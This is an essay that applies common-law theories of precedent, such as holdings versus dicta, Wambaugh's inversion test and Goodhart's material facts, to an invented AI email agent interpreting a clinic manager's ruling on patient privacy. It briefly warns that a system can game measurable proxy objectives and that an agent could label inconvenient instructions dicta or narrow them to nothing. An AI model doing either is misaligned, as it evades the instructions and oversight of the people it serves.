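# What a human ruling decides, and how far an AI should carry it

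## What it means for an AI to reuse a human ruling

A precedent is a past decision that people treat as governing or guiding later ones. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries, where judges' decisions make up much of the law, have used precedents for centuries, and legal theorists still disagree about what any single case decides. The same question now comes up for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks, such as answering mail, with little supervision. When an agent's instructions don't cover a situation, it can ask a person for a ruling, which is a decision on that one situation, given with or without reasons. When a similar situation comes up later, the agent has to work out how much of it the person has already settled.

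Take an invented example, the clinic ruling. An AI agent handles a medical clinic's email. A message comes from an address the clinic has never seen. The writer says he is a patient's adult son and asks for the date of her next appointment, so that he can drive her there. Nothing in the agent's instructions deals with relatives, so it asks the clinic's manager, who answers: "Don't tell him. We can't confirm who he is. And we never send test results by email." The agent declines to give the date. Over the following weeks five more requests come in, all equally invented:

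1. The daughter: the patient's daughter, also writing from an unknown address, sends the same request.
2. The second email: the son writes again, and the patient, told of it, does not object.
3. The phone call: the son phones from a number on file.
4. The stranger: someone with no stated connection to the patient emails to ask for the date.
5. The ambulance crew: callers who say they are an ambulance crew, and whom the clinic cannot verify, ask for the patient's allergies.

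The manager has not ruled on any of these cases. The agent can interpret the manager's reply in different ways, and each interpretation leads it to refuse different cases. A dash in the table means that the ruling, under that interpretation, neither forbids nor permits an answer.

| What the agent takes the manager to have decided | Daughter | Second email | Phone call | Stranger | Ambulance crew |
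|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not email this man the date | – | refuse | – | – | – |
| Do not tell this man the date | – | refuse | refuse | – | – |
| Do not give the date to anyone the clinic cannot identify | refuse | refuse | – | refuse | – |
| Do not give patient information to anyone the clinic cannot identify | refuse | refuse | – | refuse | refuse |
| Do not give patient information to anyone but the patient | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

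All of these readings give the right answer for the son's first email, so that email cannot help the agent choose between them. The manager's words help a little, because "Don't tell him" suggests a rule about one man, while "We can't confirm who he is" suggests a rule about everybody in the same position. A ban on telling anyone but the patient has the least support, because the manager's only reason would no longer apply if the son proved his identity. The phone call depends less on the wording than on whether a number on file confirms who is calling, given that callers can fake numbers. The manager's stated reason clearly covers the ambulance crew, but the manager was thinking about a lift to an appointment, and refusing the crew could kill the patient.

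### The parts of a judgment

Courts leave a fuller record than the manager did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists five parts of a typical common-law judgment: the facts, the legal issue in dispute, the reasoning on that issue, the ruling that resolves it, and the result (which side won). "Ruling" here means only the general answer to the legal question, not the whole decision.

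The entry's example concerns a trustee, someone who holds property on another person's behalf, who wrongfully gives that property away. The person for whom it was held sues the recipient to get it back. The recipient replies that the trustee had the legal power to transfer the property and that she took it in good faith. The court may rule that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying for it, must return it. The court considers the recipient's good faith but does not include it in the general rule.

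The manager's reply supplies only two items on that list, the result ("Don't tell him") and one short sentence of reasoning. The facts and the issue are in the agent's question, so a careless question would have spoiled the record. If the agent had written only that "a relative wants appointment details", the manager would have ruled on something else. The general answer is missing, and the left-hand column of the table lists five attempts to supply it.

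Judges often leave the same gap. The part of a ruling that binds later decision-makers is called the holding, or ratio decidendi. Judgments very rarely spell out their own holding, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent, and even when a judge does, later courts do not treat the exact wording as binding. A dictum (plural dicta) is a statement made in giving a ruling that is not part of the decision. The remark about test results looks like a dictum, though lawyers' tests for this do not always give the same answer. Some lawyers look for the holding in the rule the judge stated, others in the material facts (those the judge thought the decision depended on), and others in the reasons.

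### Follow, distinguish or overrule

Stare decisis, Latin for standing by things decided, is the doctrine that later courts must follow earlier decisions. In the strong common-law version, a court must follow a precedent even when it believes the earlier court got the law wrong. The Stanford entry points out that precedent would still matter if only correct decisions were binding. Common lawyers often assume it would add nothing, because courts must apply the law correctly anyway, but some disputes have no single right answer in the existing law, and a court that decides one changes the law without making a mistake. The clinic ruling may well be of that kind, since a careful manager could either let relatives have appointment dates or refuse. The manager's choice gives the agent guidance it lacked before.

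Any court, even the lowest, can follow a precedent that covers its case or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Only some courts can overrule a precedent, which means removing its binding force because they consider it a mistake. The English Court of Appeal, for example, could not overrule the House of Lords, for a long time the country's highest court, and ordinarily could not overrule itself.

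The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two formal limits on distinguishing. The later court's narrower ruling must keep all the factors in the earlier holding and add to them, and it must still produce the earlier result on the earlier facts. Suppose a later recipient of trust property also paid nothing but relied on the gift by using it as security for a loan. A court may let her keep it by making an exception for people who relied on a gift to their detriment. That exception would not cover the first recipient, so the first decision stands.

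The same limits apply to the clinic ruling. Suppose the agent has concluded that no unidentified person may have patient information. The ambulance crew then falls within the holding, and the agent could distinguish their case by adding an exception for when the patient's life may depend on the answer. The son would still not get the date. An exception for relatives who offer a lift would not be allowed, because the son offered one the first time and the manager still refused him. The second email is harder to decide because the patient's silence is a new fact, but it does not show that the sender is her son, which was the manager's stated worry.

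These limits are loose, because no two cases are identical and a court that dislikes a precedent can usually find some difference to justify an exception. The Stanford entry calls it unclear why lower courts should have this power to narrow what higher courts have laid down. The case for giving an agent the same latitude is weaker still, because the agent can write to the manager again, an option a later court usually lacks. But asking takes the manager's time, and an agent that asked about every daughter and every second email would have gained nothing from the first answer.

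### What kind of authority the manager has

How closely the agent should follow the manager's ruling depends on what kind of authority the ruling has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a practical authority gives them reasons to act, by issuing directives. If the ruling has practical authority, the agent must follow it even when the agent thinks it is wrong. If it has only theoretical authority, it is evidence of the right answer, and better evidence can outweigh it. Precedents have practical authority in common-law systems. In some other legal systems, they officially have only theoretical authority, and a court must justify its decision from other materials, such as legislation.

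The difference matters most when a ruling was made under poor conditions. A decision's strength as evidence depends on who made it, what arguments they heard, and how much time and information they had. The manager sent a few short sentences, perhaps without checking whether the patient's file lists a son. The message is therefore weak evidence of what the clinic ought to do, but the haste doesn't make it any less binding as a directive.

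Most theorists of authority hold that a legitimate directive gives a content-independent reason to comply. The duty comes from who issued the directive, whatever its merits. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz adds that a directive is also pre-emptive, which means it excludes certain competing reasons that the recipient should then not act on at all. This exclusion can be limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority gives the example of a workplace manager. The manager's order excludes an employee's view that some other activity would be more efficient, but it may not exclude the objection that the ordered activity is dangerous or immoral.

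That example applies to the clinic almost unchanged. The agent may be fairly sure, from what the man knows about the family, that he is the son and that a lift would help. The ruling excludes acting on that estimate, but it does not obviously exclude taking into account that the patient may die if the ambulance crew gives her a drug she is allergic to.

A human's ruling therefore seems to have both practical and theoretical authority over an AI, but on different matters. Its authority is practical within the holding, on matters in the manager's charge. On facts, the manager has only theoretical authority, and "We can't confirm who he is" is a claim of fact. If the agent finds the son's address in an old record, it has good reason to doubt the claim and tell the manager, but not to send the date on its own initiative. Outside the holding, the ruling does not bind the agent, but it is still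 evidence of what the manager would want. This arrangement is weakest at the boundary, because the theories differ on where the holding ends, and an agent that reads the holding too narrowly will treat orders as mere evidence.

The manager can drop the clinic ruling tomorrow, but the agent cannot, because the decision was never its own. The Stanford entry on precedent observes that individuals do not normally feel bound by their past decisions. They reopen a question when they come to doubt the answer. Institutions often treat their past decisions as a constraint, partly for consistency, so that two families in the same situation get the same treatment from the same clinic. The entry accepts that argument for sound decisions but denies that it justifies repeating wrong ones.

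### Why an agent would ask at all

None of this would arise if the agent's designers could give it a complete objective at the start. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot write rules that settle every case, and Caputo (2025) applies them to AI in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. Lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, which Hart called "relative ignorance of fact", and they have not settled what they want in the situations they failed to foresee, which he called "relative indeterminacy of aim".

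More effort can partly reduce ignorance of fact. With more time, whoever wrote the clinic agent's instructions might have thought of relatives. Indeterminacy of aim is harder to resolve, because the clinic may have had no view about how to weigh family convenience against a patient's privacy until somebody had to answer the son. An objective written before then would have contained a guess.

Broad principles do not remove the difficulty. Caputo discusses an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a single general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model did surprisingly well, and detected harmful content better than a model trained on human feedback. But the researchers conceded that such a principle leaves the AI to interpret it. Numerical objectives fail differently, because a system can learn to score well on a measurable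 stand-in for the goal while neglecting the goal itself. Developers also give little guidance on how to interpret their principles, offering only a handful of short scenarios for one like "uphold fairness", according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026).

Asking postpones the decision until the facts are known and someone has had to form a view. Some agents were already doing this in a modest way by 2025. Caputo describes systems that browse the web for a user and check in when they need credit card details or have to choose how to proceed. Asking only works if someone is there to answer, and the ambulance crew can't count on that at three in the morning.

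### Judges and models

Caputo argues more broadly that judging shares a structure with AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act on human values and wishes. A judge extrapolates from precedents to a new dispute, much as a language model extrapolates from its training data to a new prompt. In both cases, several extrapolations may fit the past equally well, so choosing among them requires something else, such as a principle or a value. He proposes that each field borrow from the other, for instance by supplementing the written principles in AI training with human decisions on concrete cases.

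The parallel is helpful but inexact in several places. Most training data is text that nobody issued as a decision, so calling it precedent stretches the word. The manager's reply to the agent is much closer to precedent. Caputo himself notes another difference. The ideal judge of the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejects any reading of past cases that states no principle of justice, whereas a model in its first phase of training fits whatever patterns the data contain.

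For the clinic, the institutional differences matter more. A judge holds an office with defined powers, has colleagues who may notice an odd reading, and gives reasons that the losing side can challenge in a higher court. Outside constitutional law, a legislature can also override the rules that courts have drawn from their precedents. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts legal systems, which use transparent appellate review to police interpretation, with the pipelines that developers use to align AI systems, which offer no comparable protection. Judges can be allowed to stretch and narrow precedents as freely as they do largely because of the checks on them. The clinic's agent has much of the same freedom with hardly any of the checks. If it turns the ambulance crew away because of a reply about a lift, nobody will review its reading until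 the manager does the next morning.

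## Separating what a ruling decides from what is said along the way

On the traditional view, which lawyers call the classical theory, a case decides whatever rule the judge gave as the basis for the result. Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, takes his definition from the legal scholar J.L. Montrose, who described the holding as "the principle of law propounded by the judge as the basis of his decision". John Salmond added, in his textbook on jurisprudence, that the decision itself binds only the two sides in the dispute, while the principle inside it has the force of law for everybody else. In the clinic, the refusal would settle the son's request and the principle behind it would settle the daughter's.

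In Lücke's description of the method, a later judge looks through the judgment for a convenient statement of a rule, checks that the decision was based on that rule, and applies it to new facts much like a statute.

The clinic's agent will find only one sentence in the manager's reply that has the form of a general rule, "we never send test results by email", and it has nothing to do with what the son wanted. If the agent insists on a stated rule, it will either pick that sentence or conclude that the manager decided nothing beyond the son's request. Some court judgments state no rule at all. The judgment in *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864, is a single sentence announcing that the defendants win. On the classical theory it has no holding, yet Lücke notes that generations of lawyers have debated its effect as a precedent.

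Even a clearly stated rule may be too broad or too narrow. In *Quinn v Leatham* (1901), Lord Halsbury warned that the general expressions in a judgment do not set out the whole law and are "governed and qualified by the particular facts of the case". Lücke's example of an overly broad rule is the principle about holding people to their promises that Mr Justice Denning stated in *High Trees* (1947), which the Court of Appeal had to limit a few years later. If the manager had written "never tell relatives anything", an agent following Halsbury would still read those words as the answer to a question about an unidentified man and an appointment date.

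### Wambaugh's inversion test

English judges were disregarding some judicial remarks long before they had reliable law reports. In 1673 Chief Justice Vaughan said that an opinion given in court does not count as a judicial opinion if the court could have reached the same judgment without it or with the opposite opinion. He called such an opinion a "gratis dictum", or gratuitous remark.

Eugene Wambaugh, an American law professor, turned this idea into a procedure in the 1890s. Abramowicz and Stearns (2005), in *Defining Dicta*, set out his instructions:

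1. Frame carefully the proposition of law that the case is supposed to establish.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Ask whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind.

If the answer is yes, the original proposition is a dictum. Wambaugh thought that even a beginner could do this.

The remark about test results is easy to classify as a dictum. Its reverse is "the clinic sends test results by email", and a manager who believed that could still have refused the son, who wanted an appointment date and never mentioned results.

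"We can't confirm who he is" is harder to test, because it states a fact about one man and the test needs a rule. The agent has to supply one, perhaps "the clinic does not give appointment dates to people it cannot identify". If the clinic did give dates to such people, the manager's only stated reason for refusing the son would disappear, so the rule seems to pass the test.

It passes only if the agent ignores reasons that the manager might have had but did not mention. For example, the patient may never have agreed to let her family know about her appointments, so the manager could have refused the son anyway. An unmentioned reason like this is nearly always available, so if such reasons count, hardly any proposition is necessary to any decision. Wambaugh said they do not count. Abramowicz and Stearns find that hard to reconcile with his own test, which depends on whether the decision *could*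 have been the same.

Wambaugh's instruction to insert a reversing word also doesn't settle how completely to deny a broad rule. Suppose the agent frames the rule as "the clinic does not give patient information to people it cannot identify", which would cover the ambulance crew. If the agent reverses it completely, so that unidentified people get whatever they ask for, the son gets the appointment date and the rule passes. But a manager could also reject the rule only in part, by releasing some kinds of information to unidentified people but not appointment dates. That manager would still refuse the son, so the rule fails.

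On the stricter version, a broad rule stops being binding as soon as anyone thinks of a narrower one that gives the same result. Abramowicz and Stearns reply that courts do not treat broad rulings this way. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), two of three federal appeal judges ruled that a law school could not use race to promote diversity at all, while the third would have struck down the school's programme on narrower grounds. Whether or not the two judges were right, nobody doubted that their broad view was the court's holding. The stricter version would be an especially poor rule for an AI, because a capable system can always think of a narrower ground and could narrow any instruction to almost nothing.

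### When a ruling rests on two reasons

The test's best-known fault appears when a decision has two independent grounds. Suppose the manager had written, "Don't tell him. We can't confirm who he is, and the patient hasn't agreed to let us talk to her family." Each reason is enough for a refusal, so if the agent reverses the rule about identity or the rule about consent, the other still keeps the date from the son. Under Wambaugh's test both reasons are therefore dicta, and the reply contains no holding, although either reason would have been a holding if the manager had given it alone. When the daughter writes the next day, the agent would be free to answer her, even though both reasons apply to her too.

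The US Supreme Court has said that when a decision rests on two or more grounds, none of them can be set aside as a dictum. In *United States v. Johnson* (2001), judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed about what counts as a dictum. Judge Tashima relied on the dictionary definition, under which anything unnecessary to the result is a dictum. Judge Kozinski answered that a case with two alternative holdings would then have none, since either could be removed without changing the result. He preferred to count as a holding every issue the court had undeniably decided, leaving out remarks made casually or without analysis. Abramowicz and Stearns object that this would let judges make law on any subject they discussed at length.

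Wambaugh had seen the problem. He wrote that if a case had several grounds and nobody could tell which one the court thought conclusive, it had some authority on each but could not be an authority "of the strongest sort" on any. That is sensible as a point about evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the agent should answer the daughter.

### A path from the facts to the result

Abramowicz and Stearns drop the requirement that a holding be necessary to the result. They picture a judgment as one or more paths that the court chose to take from the facts to the result. A proposition on a chosen path is part of the holding if it meets three conditions, and every other proposition in the judgment is a dictum.

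A proposition is part of the holding only if the court *actually decided* it. The court need not have stated it explicitly, but a point it merely assumed for the sake of argument does not qualify, and writing "we hold" before a side remark does not make it a holding. When a step in the reasoning is only implied, lower courts must accept at least the narrowest version that makes the judgment consistent. The agent is in a similar position because the manager never stated a rule about identification. It has to accept at least that doubt about the son's identity was enough reason to withhold an appointment date. This covers the daughter and the stranger, but it doesn't settle the ambulance crew's request, which is for allergies rather than an appointment date.

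The proposition must also be *based on the facts of the case*, which rules out answers to hypothetical questions. The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart had already classed conclusions drawn from hypothetical facts as dicta. Abramowicz and Stearns give the example of *Bakke*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about a medical school that reserved sixteen of its hundred places for minority applicants. The Court struck down that quota, but it could not also have held that a high school's scheme without a quota was unlawful, because no high school was involved. It could instead have based its decision on a rule forbidding every official use of race, which would have covered the high school's scheme as well.

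Finally, the proposition must *lead to the judgment*; otherwise it is a dictum. It can still favor the losing side, as when a court finds that someone is entitled to sue and then rejects the claim on its merits. Abramowicz and Stearns compare this to a driver who has to go south for a stretch to reach a road north.

The remark about test results fails the definition's condition about facts, because nobody had asked for results, and its condition about leading to the judgment, because a policy on results is no reason to withhold a date. Wambaugh's test gives the same result for that remark but a different result for the reply with two reasons. Under the definition, when a manager cites both identity and consent, both reasons are holdings because each is enough on its own to support the refusal.

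Abramowicz and Stearns give two main arguments for that result. A judge with two good grounds may rest the decision on either, so letting the judge use both adds little power. And if a second ground stripped the first of its force as precedent, a judge who wanted one side to win without setting a precedent could add another reason. Likewise, a manager at the clinic who gives two reasons presumably wants the agent to remember both.

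Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, reports that several American state courts and one federal appeals court define a holding more broadly, as any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. The broader definition matters when a decision-maker concedes a point to the losing side. Suppose the manager had written, "Family can have dates by email, but we can't confirm who he is." The concession isn't part of the reasoning for refusing the son, but it answers a question the agent had raised, so these courts would count it as a holding.

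| What the manager says while refusing the son | Wambaugh's test | Abramowicz and Stearns | Adjudicative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We never send test results by email" | dictum | dictum | dictum |
| "We can't confirm who he is", as the only reason | holding | holding | holding |
| "We can't confirm who he is", together with the lack of consent | dictum | holding | holding |
| "Family can have dates by email" | dictum | probably dictum | holding |

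An agent would be foolish to ignore the concession about family, whether or not it counts as part of the ruling, because the manager has just said what the clinic allows. Here the adjudicative model is most like the way people take instructions at work.

### Why a dictum counts for less

Judge Richard Posner listed the reasons for discounting dicta in *United States v. Crawley* (1988), an opinion that Abramowicz and Stearns quote. Most of them concern how carefully the passage was considered. A judge may not have thought hard about a passage that made no difference to the result. If the passage doesn't rest on the facts of the case, the judge may have lacked the experience to get it right. If neither side raised the point, nobody argued against it. Posner's last reason is that a federal court has authority only to decide the dispute in front of it, and a passing remark may not be part of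 that decision.

Abramowicz and Stearns put more weight on judicial power than Posner did. Judges do not choose which cases come to them, which limits how much law any one judge can make. A judge who could settle any question in any case would choose the questions he or she felt most strongly about. They therefore deny that careful thought is enough to turn a remark into a holding.

The worry about care applies to the clinic's manager. The agent had not asked about test results, so the manager was probably not thinking of a patient who wants her own results, or a surgeon who needs them within the hour. The worry about power mostly does not apply, because the manager is not limited to deciding one email at a time and can make a rule about test results on any day and for any reason. A general statement on a subject outside the case, which would be an overreach from a judge, may be an ordinary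 instruction from a manager that happens to arrive in the same message as a ruling. An AI that adopted the lawyers' distinction in full would hold the manager to a limit meant for judges.

There is also a case for taking courts' dicta seriously. In Badawi and Baker's economic model of appeal courts, dicta make cases easier for lower courts to decide, because they show how the higher court would resolve cases that are not yet before it. In a famous example from *Bakke*, Justice Powell, whose opinion announced the result, added that a university could lawfully treat race as one favourable factor among many, as Harvard did. Harvard's plan was not before the Court, and Abramowicz and Stearns think the passage may well have been a dictum. It was still the best available evidence in 1980 of what the Court would accept, and it gave universities a fairly clear guide for designing their admissions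 for years afterwards.

### What courts do with dicta

*Dicta, Schmicta* (Klein and Devins, 2013) reports the first systematic count of how often lower courts refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it was a dictum. Such refusals would be common if the distinction between holdings and dicta mattered as much in practice as it does in law schools. Klein and Devins searched Westlaw, a legal database, for American federal and state decisions from 2008 to 2010 that mentioned the distinction, then coded whether the court had used it to reject something a higher court had said.

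Klein and Devins found that nearly 14,000 of about 700,000 reported cases alluded to the distinction between holding and dictum. A lower court declined to follow a higher court's statement because it was a dictum in only about 220 cases, or fewer than one in 3,000 of those reported. The rate was about one in 2,000 for federal trial courts and one in 4,000 for both federal appeals courts and state courts. Lawyers showed much more interest in the distinction, referring to dicta 8,406 times in federal appeals court briefs over the same three years.

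Most of the 700,000 cases probably involved no dictum that anyone wanted to escape, so these figures do not show that courts follow dicta 2,999 times out of 3,000. The count also cannot show how often a judge disliked a dictum and followed it anyway, and it misses any judge who ignored an unwelcome dictum without comment or distinguished the case on its facts. The 14,000 mentions are a more useful comparison. Judges who mentioned the distinction between holding and dictum used it against a higher court in fewer than two cases in a hundred, though a court may mention it for other reasons.

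Other scholars describe the same gap between doctrine and practice. Randy Kozel argues in *The Scope of Precedent* (2014) that courts often take an "inclusive view" of precedent, under which even sweeping and unnecessary propositions influence later cases. In a 2005 lecture, the federal judge Pierre Leval complained that judges often treat dicta as binding law.

The habit of following dicta may be fairly recent. *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?*, by Devins and Klein, examined how federal trial judges cited higher courts over eighty years. Between 1932 and 1972, the judges resisted a substantial proportion of the precedents they cited, but since 1982 they have become much more likely to follow them. Devins and Klein list electronic legal research, greater reliance on law clerks and growing caseloads among the causes. Part of the deference may therefore come from lack of time, so the fact that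 busy judges follow dicta is weak evidence that they should.

Blackman (2013), in *Much Ado About Dictum*, has the opposite worry. He argues that the label is entirely subjective, so judges can use it to evade a precedent without justifying the departure. The low count suggests that lower courts seldom do this openly, but it is less reassuring about an AI agent, which has no professional training in when to use the label and may be under pressure to finish a task. If the agent can call any inconvenient sentence a dictum, it can find a reason to ignore most instructions.

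### Follow the remark, discount it or ask

Suppose the patient now emails from her usual address and asks the agent for her own blood test results. The manager's remark is a dictum under every test in the table, so the clinic ruling does not forbid the agent to send them, but the agent should still refuse. "We never send test results by email" reads like a report of a policy that existed before the son wrote, and a manager is well placed to know the clinic's policies. If the policy exists, it binds the agent, and the remark is just how the agent learned of it. The Daily Journal's *What is necessary and what is wise* (2025) compares a holding to a boss's command and a dictum to a boss's suggestion, which doesn't quite fit here because people don't say "never" when they make a suggestion.

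The consequences of a mistake also favor refusing. If the agent wrongly refuses, the patient has to telephone or wait a day, but if it wrongly sends the results, it can't get them back.

Discounting a passing remark makes more sense when someone wants to use it as a permission. "We never send test results by email" does not mean that the clinic will read results out over the phone, or that it may email everything else. The manager was ruling something out and had no reason to consider what to allow. Posner's doubts about care apply fully here, because we can infer something from what a passing remark leaves out only if the speaker thought about the whole subject.

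The agent should ask someone at the clinic when following the remark could do serious harm. For example, a surgeon at another hospital may email for a result she needs before an operation. The manager almost certainly didn't have her in mind when writing "never", but the agent can't verify a surgeon by email any better than it can verify an ambulance crew, so it shouldn't simply make an exception for her. It should contact someone at the clinic at once, by telephone if necessary.

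The agent can avoid most of this trouble by asking about the remark while the manager still has the son's email open: "Is that a rule for all test results, and does it apply to the patient herself?"

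## Goodhart's theory: the material facts and the decision

Wambaugh's test and its successors need a proposition of law to work on, and the clinic's manager did not supply one. Arthur Goodhart, an American-born lawyer who later became Professor of Jurisprudence at Oxford, thought that a later court could do without it. In *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case*, which the Yale Law Journal published in 1930, he argued that the holding consists of the facts the judge treated as material, together with the decision the judge based on them. (Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, comes from his son Charles, an economist.)

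### Why not the reasons or the stated rule

Goodhart did not look for the holding in the judge's reasons, because a precedent can stand even when the reasons given for it are bad. In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), a butcher's employee sued his employer over an injury at work and lost. Goodhart called Lord Abinger's reasons "palpably incorrect", yet the case was good law when Goodhart wrote. Other judgments give hardly any reasons. In *Oliver v Saddler* (1929), where the issue was whether one party owed another a duty of care, Goodhart found no clear legal reasons, so a later court had only the facts and the result to rely on.

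He also rejected the judge's stated rule. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, cites appeals in which several judges state unrelated rules. Even a single judge may state no rule, or one that is too wide, as in *High Trees*.

*Barwick v English Joint Stock Bank* (1867) has the opposite fault. A bank's employee had committed a fraud, unusually, for the bank's benefit rather than his own. Mr Justice Willes said that an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job "and for his master's benefit". In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), the employee had cheated for his own benefit. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, and Willes was criticised for stating the rule too narrowly. The clinic's agent would make a similar mistake if the manager wrote "we don't give dates to sons who email" and the agent gave one to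 the daughter.

Some American scholars had drawn a more radical conclusion from these difficulties. Herman Oliphant held that a later court should look at what a judge did, not what the judge said, and so should compare results with everything in the record. Goodhart thought this was wrong too, because judges decide cases as they see them, and a fact they never considered cannot have influenced the decision. Fordham (1931), reviewing Goodhart's *Essays in Jurisprudence and the Common Law*, reports that Goodhart even disapproved of American law libraries for collecting the complete records of cases.

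In Goodhart's theory, the judge's words therefore still matter, but mainly as evidence of which facts the judge treated as material. Goodhart's best-known sentence is "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law."

### From the facts to a holding

Goodhart ended his article with a list of rules for sorting the facts. In the order in which a reader would use them, they come to roughly this:

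1. Discard facts about person, time, place, kind and amount, unless the judge said that they were material.
2. Take the other facts as the opinion states them, even if the court's records show something different.
3. Keep the facts that the judge called material. Strike out the facts that the judge called immaterial or treated that way. If the opinion leaves out a fact that is in the record, presume that the judge thought it immaterial.
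4. If the opinion does not sort the facts, or there is no opinion, keep all the facts that remain.
5. Join those facts to the result.

In Goodhart's example of what the last step produces, a court finds facts A, B and C, treats A as immaterial, and reaches result X. A later court that finds B and C must also reach X, whether or not A is present. If the later case contains a new fact, D, and the court considers D material, the earlier case is not a direct authority, though it may still be useful as an analogy.

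If we take the facts from the opinion, a holding can rest on something that never happened. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The House of Lords ruled that, on those facts, the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, and sent the case back for trial. One of the parties died before the trial, so nobody ever established whether there was a snail. Lücke notes that this makes no difference to the ruling. Likewise, the clinic ruling concerns a man the clinic could not identify, even if he later turns out to be the patient's son.

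The presumption about facts that the opinion leaves out is less secure. Samek, in *The Dynamic Model of the Judicial Process and the Ratio Decidendi* (1964), points out that a judge may not mention that somebody was an adult, or sane, or had no criminal record, without thinking these facts irrelevant. People leave out what they take for granted as readily as what they think unimportant. The clinic's manager was writing in a hurry and left out nearly everything.

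### The presumption against wide principles

Goodhart told readers to treat a fact as material when in doubt because he thought there was a presumption against wide principles of law. The fewer material facts a holding contains, the more later cases will match it. Each fact a reader leaves out therefore extends the decision to people the judge may not have considered, and Goodhart wanted some sign that the judge intended this.

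He illustrated the point with *Hambrook v Stokes* (1925). A driver had left a lorry unattended, with its engine running, at the top of a steep, narrow street. According to a speech that the UK Supreme Court published, a pregnant woman was walking up the street, and her children had gone ahead round a sharp corner. The lorry came down towards her and hit a wall just before it reached her, but she suffered shock from fear for her children. She later died, and her husband sued.

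Goodhart asked whether it mattered that she was the children's mother. If the judges treated that fact as immaterial, the family of any bystander who died of shock in similar circumstances could recover damages. If they treated it as material, the case would help only the families of mothers, or perhaps of parents. If they gave no indication either way, a later court would have to treat the fact as material and accept the narrower holding.

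The judges disagreed about which facts were material. Law Planet's *Hambrook v Stokes Case Summary 1925* reports that Lord Justice Bankes would allow the claim if the woman's shock came from what she saw or realised for herself, and from fear of injury to herself or her children. Lord Justice Atkin's test was wider. Under Goodhart's theory, when judges agree on the result but differ about the material facts, the holding must include every fact that any of them thought material. The woman's relationship to her children therefore remains a material fact, and a bystander's family could not rely on *Hambrook* alone. Decades later, in *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, the House of Lords took the cases to have established that a person can claim for shock without having feared for his or her own safety, which is true under either test.

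*Rylands v Fletcher* shows how much a court can change by leaving one fact out. The defendants in the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) owned a mill and had a reservoir built to supply it. The contractors carelessly failed to block some disused mine shafts under the site, and the water ran through them into a neighbour's mine. Goodhart reduced the case to three facts:

- The defendants had a reservoir built on their land.
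- The contractors who built it were negligent.
- Water escaped and damaged the neighbour's property.

The judges did not rest their decision on the second fact, the contractors' negligence. If the holding included it, the case would be about an owner's liability for careless contractors. Lord Cranworth, quoted in e-lawresources' *Rylands v Fletcher*, said that someone who brings a dangerous thing onto land is responsible if it escapes, "however careful he may have been". Because the holding leaves out negligence, the owner is liable even if nobody was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability, and on Goodhart's account the court created it by treating negligence as immaterial.

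His summary, though, omits the limit to "non-natural" uses of land. The e-lawresources case note gives the holding as strict liability for damage from such a use. The bare facts of a reservoir and an escape of water do not contain that limit, so a later court has to get it from what the judges said about those facts.

### A result with no reasons

Goodhart's method is most useful when the judge explains nothing. Under the classical theory, *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* has no holding, because the Court of Exchequer's judgment is one sentence long, but the report of the case sets out the facts quite fully. Raffles had agreed to sell Wichelhaus and his partners 125 bales of cotton, "to arrive ex 'Peerless' from Bombay". Two ships called *Peerless* sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyers said they had meant the October ship and refused the cotton that came on the December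 one. Raffles argued that this was no defence even if it was true, so the court had to assume it was true when deciding the case.

While the seller's lawyer was speaking, Chief Baron Pollock compared the sale to a purchase of wine from a particular estate when there are two estates of that name. Baron Martin said the seller was holding the buyers to a different contract from the one they had made. The buyers' lawyer, Mellish, then argued that the two sides had meant different ships, so they had never agreed and there was no contract. The judges stopped him there and gave judgment for the buyers.

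Goodhart's procedure lets us state a holding without knowing which of these arguments persuaded the court. The names, the cotton, the number of bales and the ports are immaterial. Strictly, the sailing months are too, as facts of time, although Pollock thought them worth pointing out. The remaining facts are that the contract identified the goods by the ship carrying them, that two ships fitted the description, that the buyers meant one, and that the seller offered goods from the other. On those facts the buyers may refuse the goods.

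This is enough to decide the next case about two ships with one name, but not much else. If Mellish was right, there was no contract and neither side owed the other anything. Martin's remark could instead mean that there was a valid contract for the October cotton. The buyers win either way, so a later court cannot tell from the result whether they could have sued Raffles if he had refused to deliver the October cotton.

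Fordham saw that holdings of this sort would be narrower than the court would probably want, and therefore only tentative. A later case might well show that some of the facts had not mattered. This did not trouble him much, because courts generally omitted an opinion only when earlier cases had already dealt with the same kind of facts. A clinic manager, by contrast, is more likely to send a bare "no" to a new question, because there is no time to think it through.

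### The clinic ruling with and without its reason

Suppose first that the manager had replied only "Don't tell him." The facts are those in the agent's question: a man emailed from an unknown address, said he was the patient's adult son, asked for her appointment date, and offered to drive her there. The agent can drop the man's name and the day he wrote. The manager did not say which of the other facts mattered, so the agent keeps them all. The holding is that the agent should not give a patient's appointment date to someone who emails from an unknown address, says he is her adult son, and offers to drive her there.

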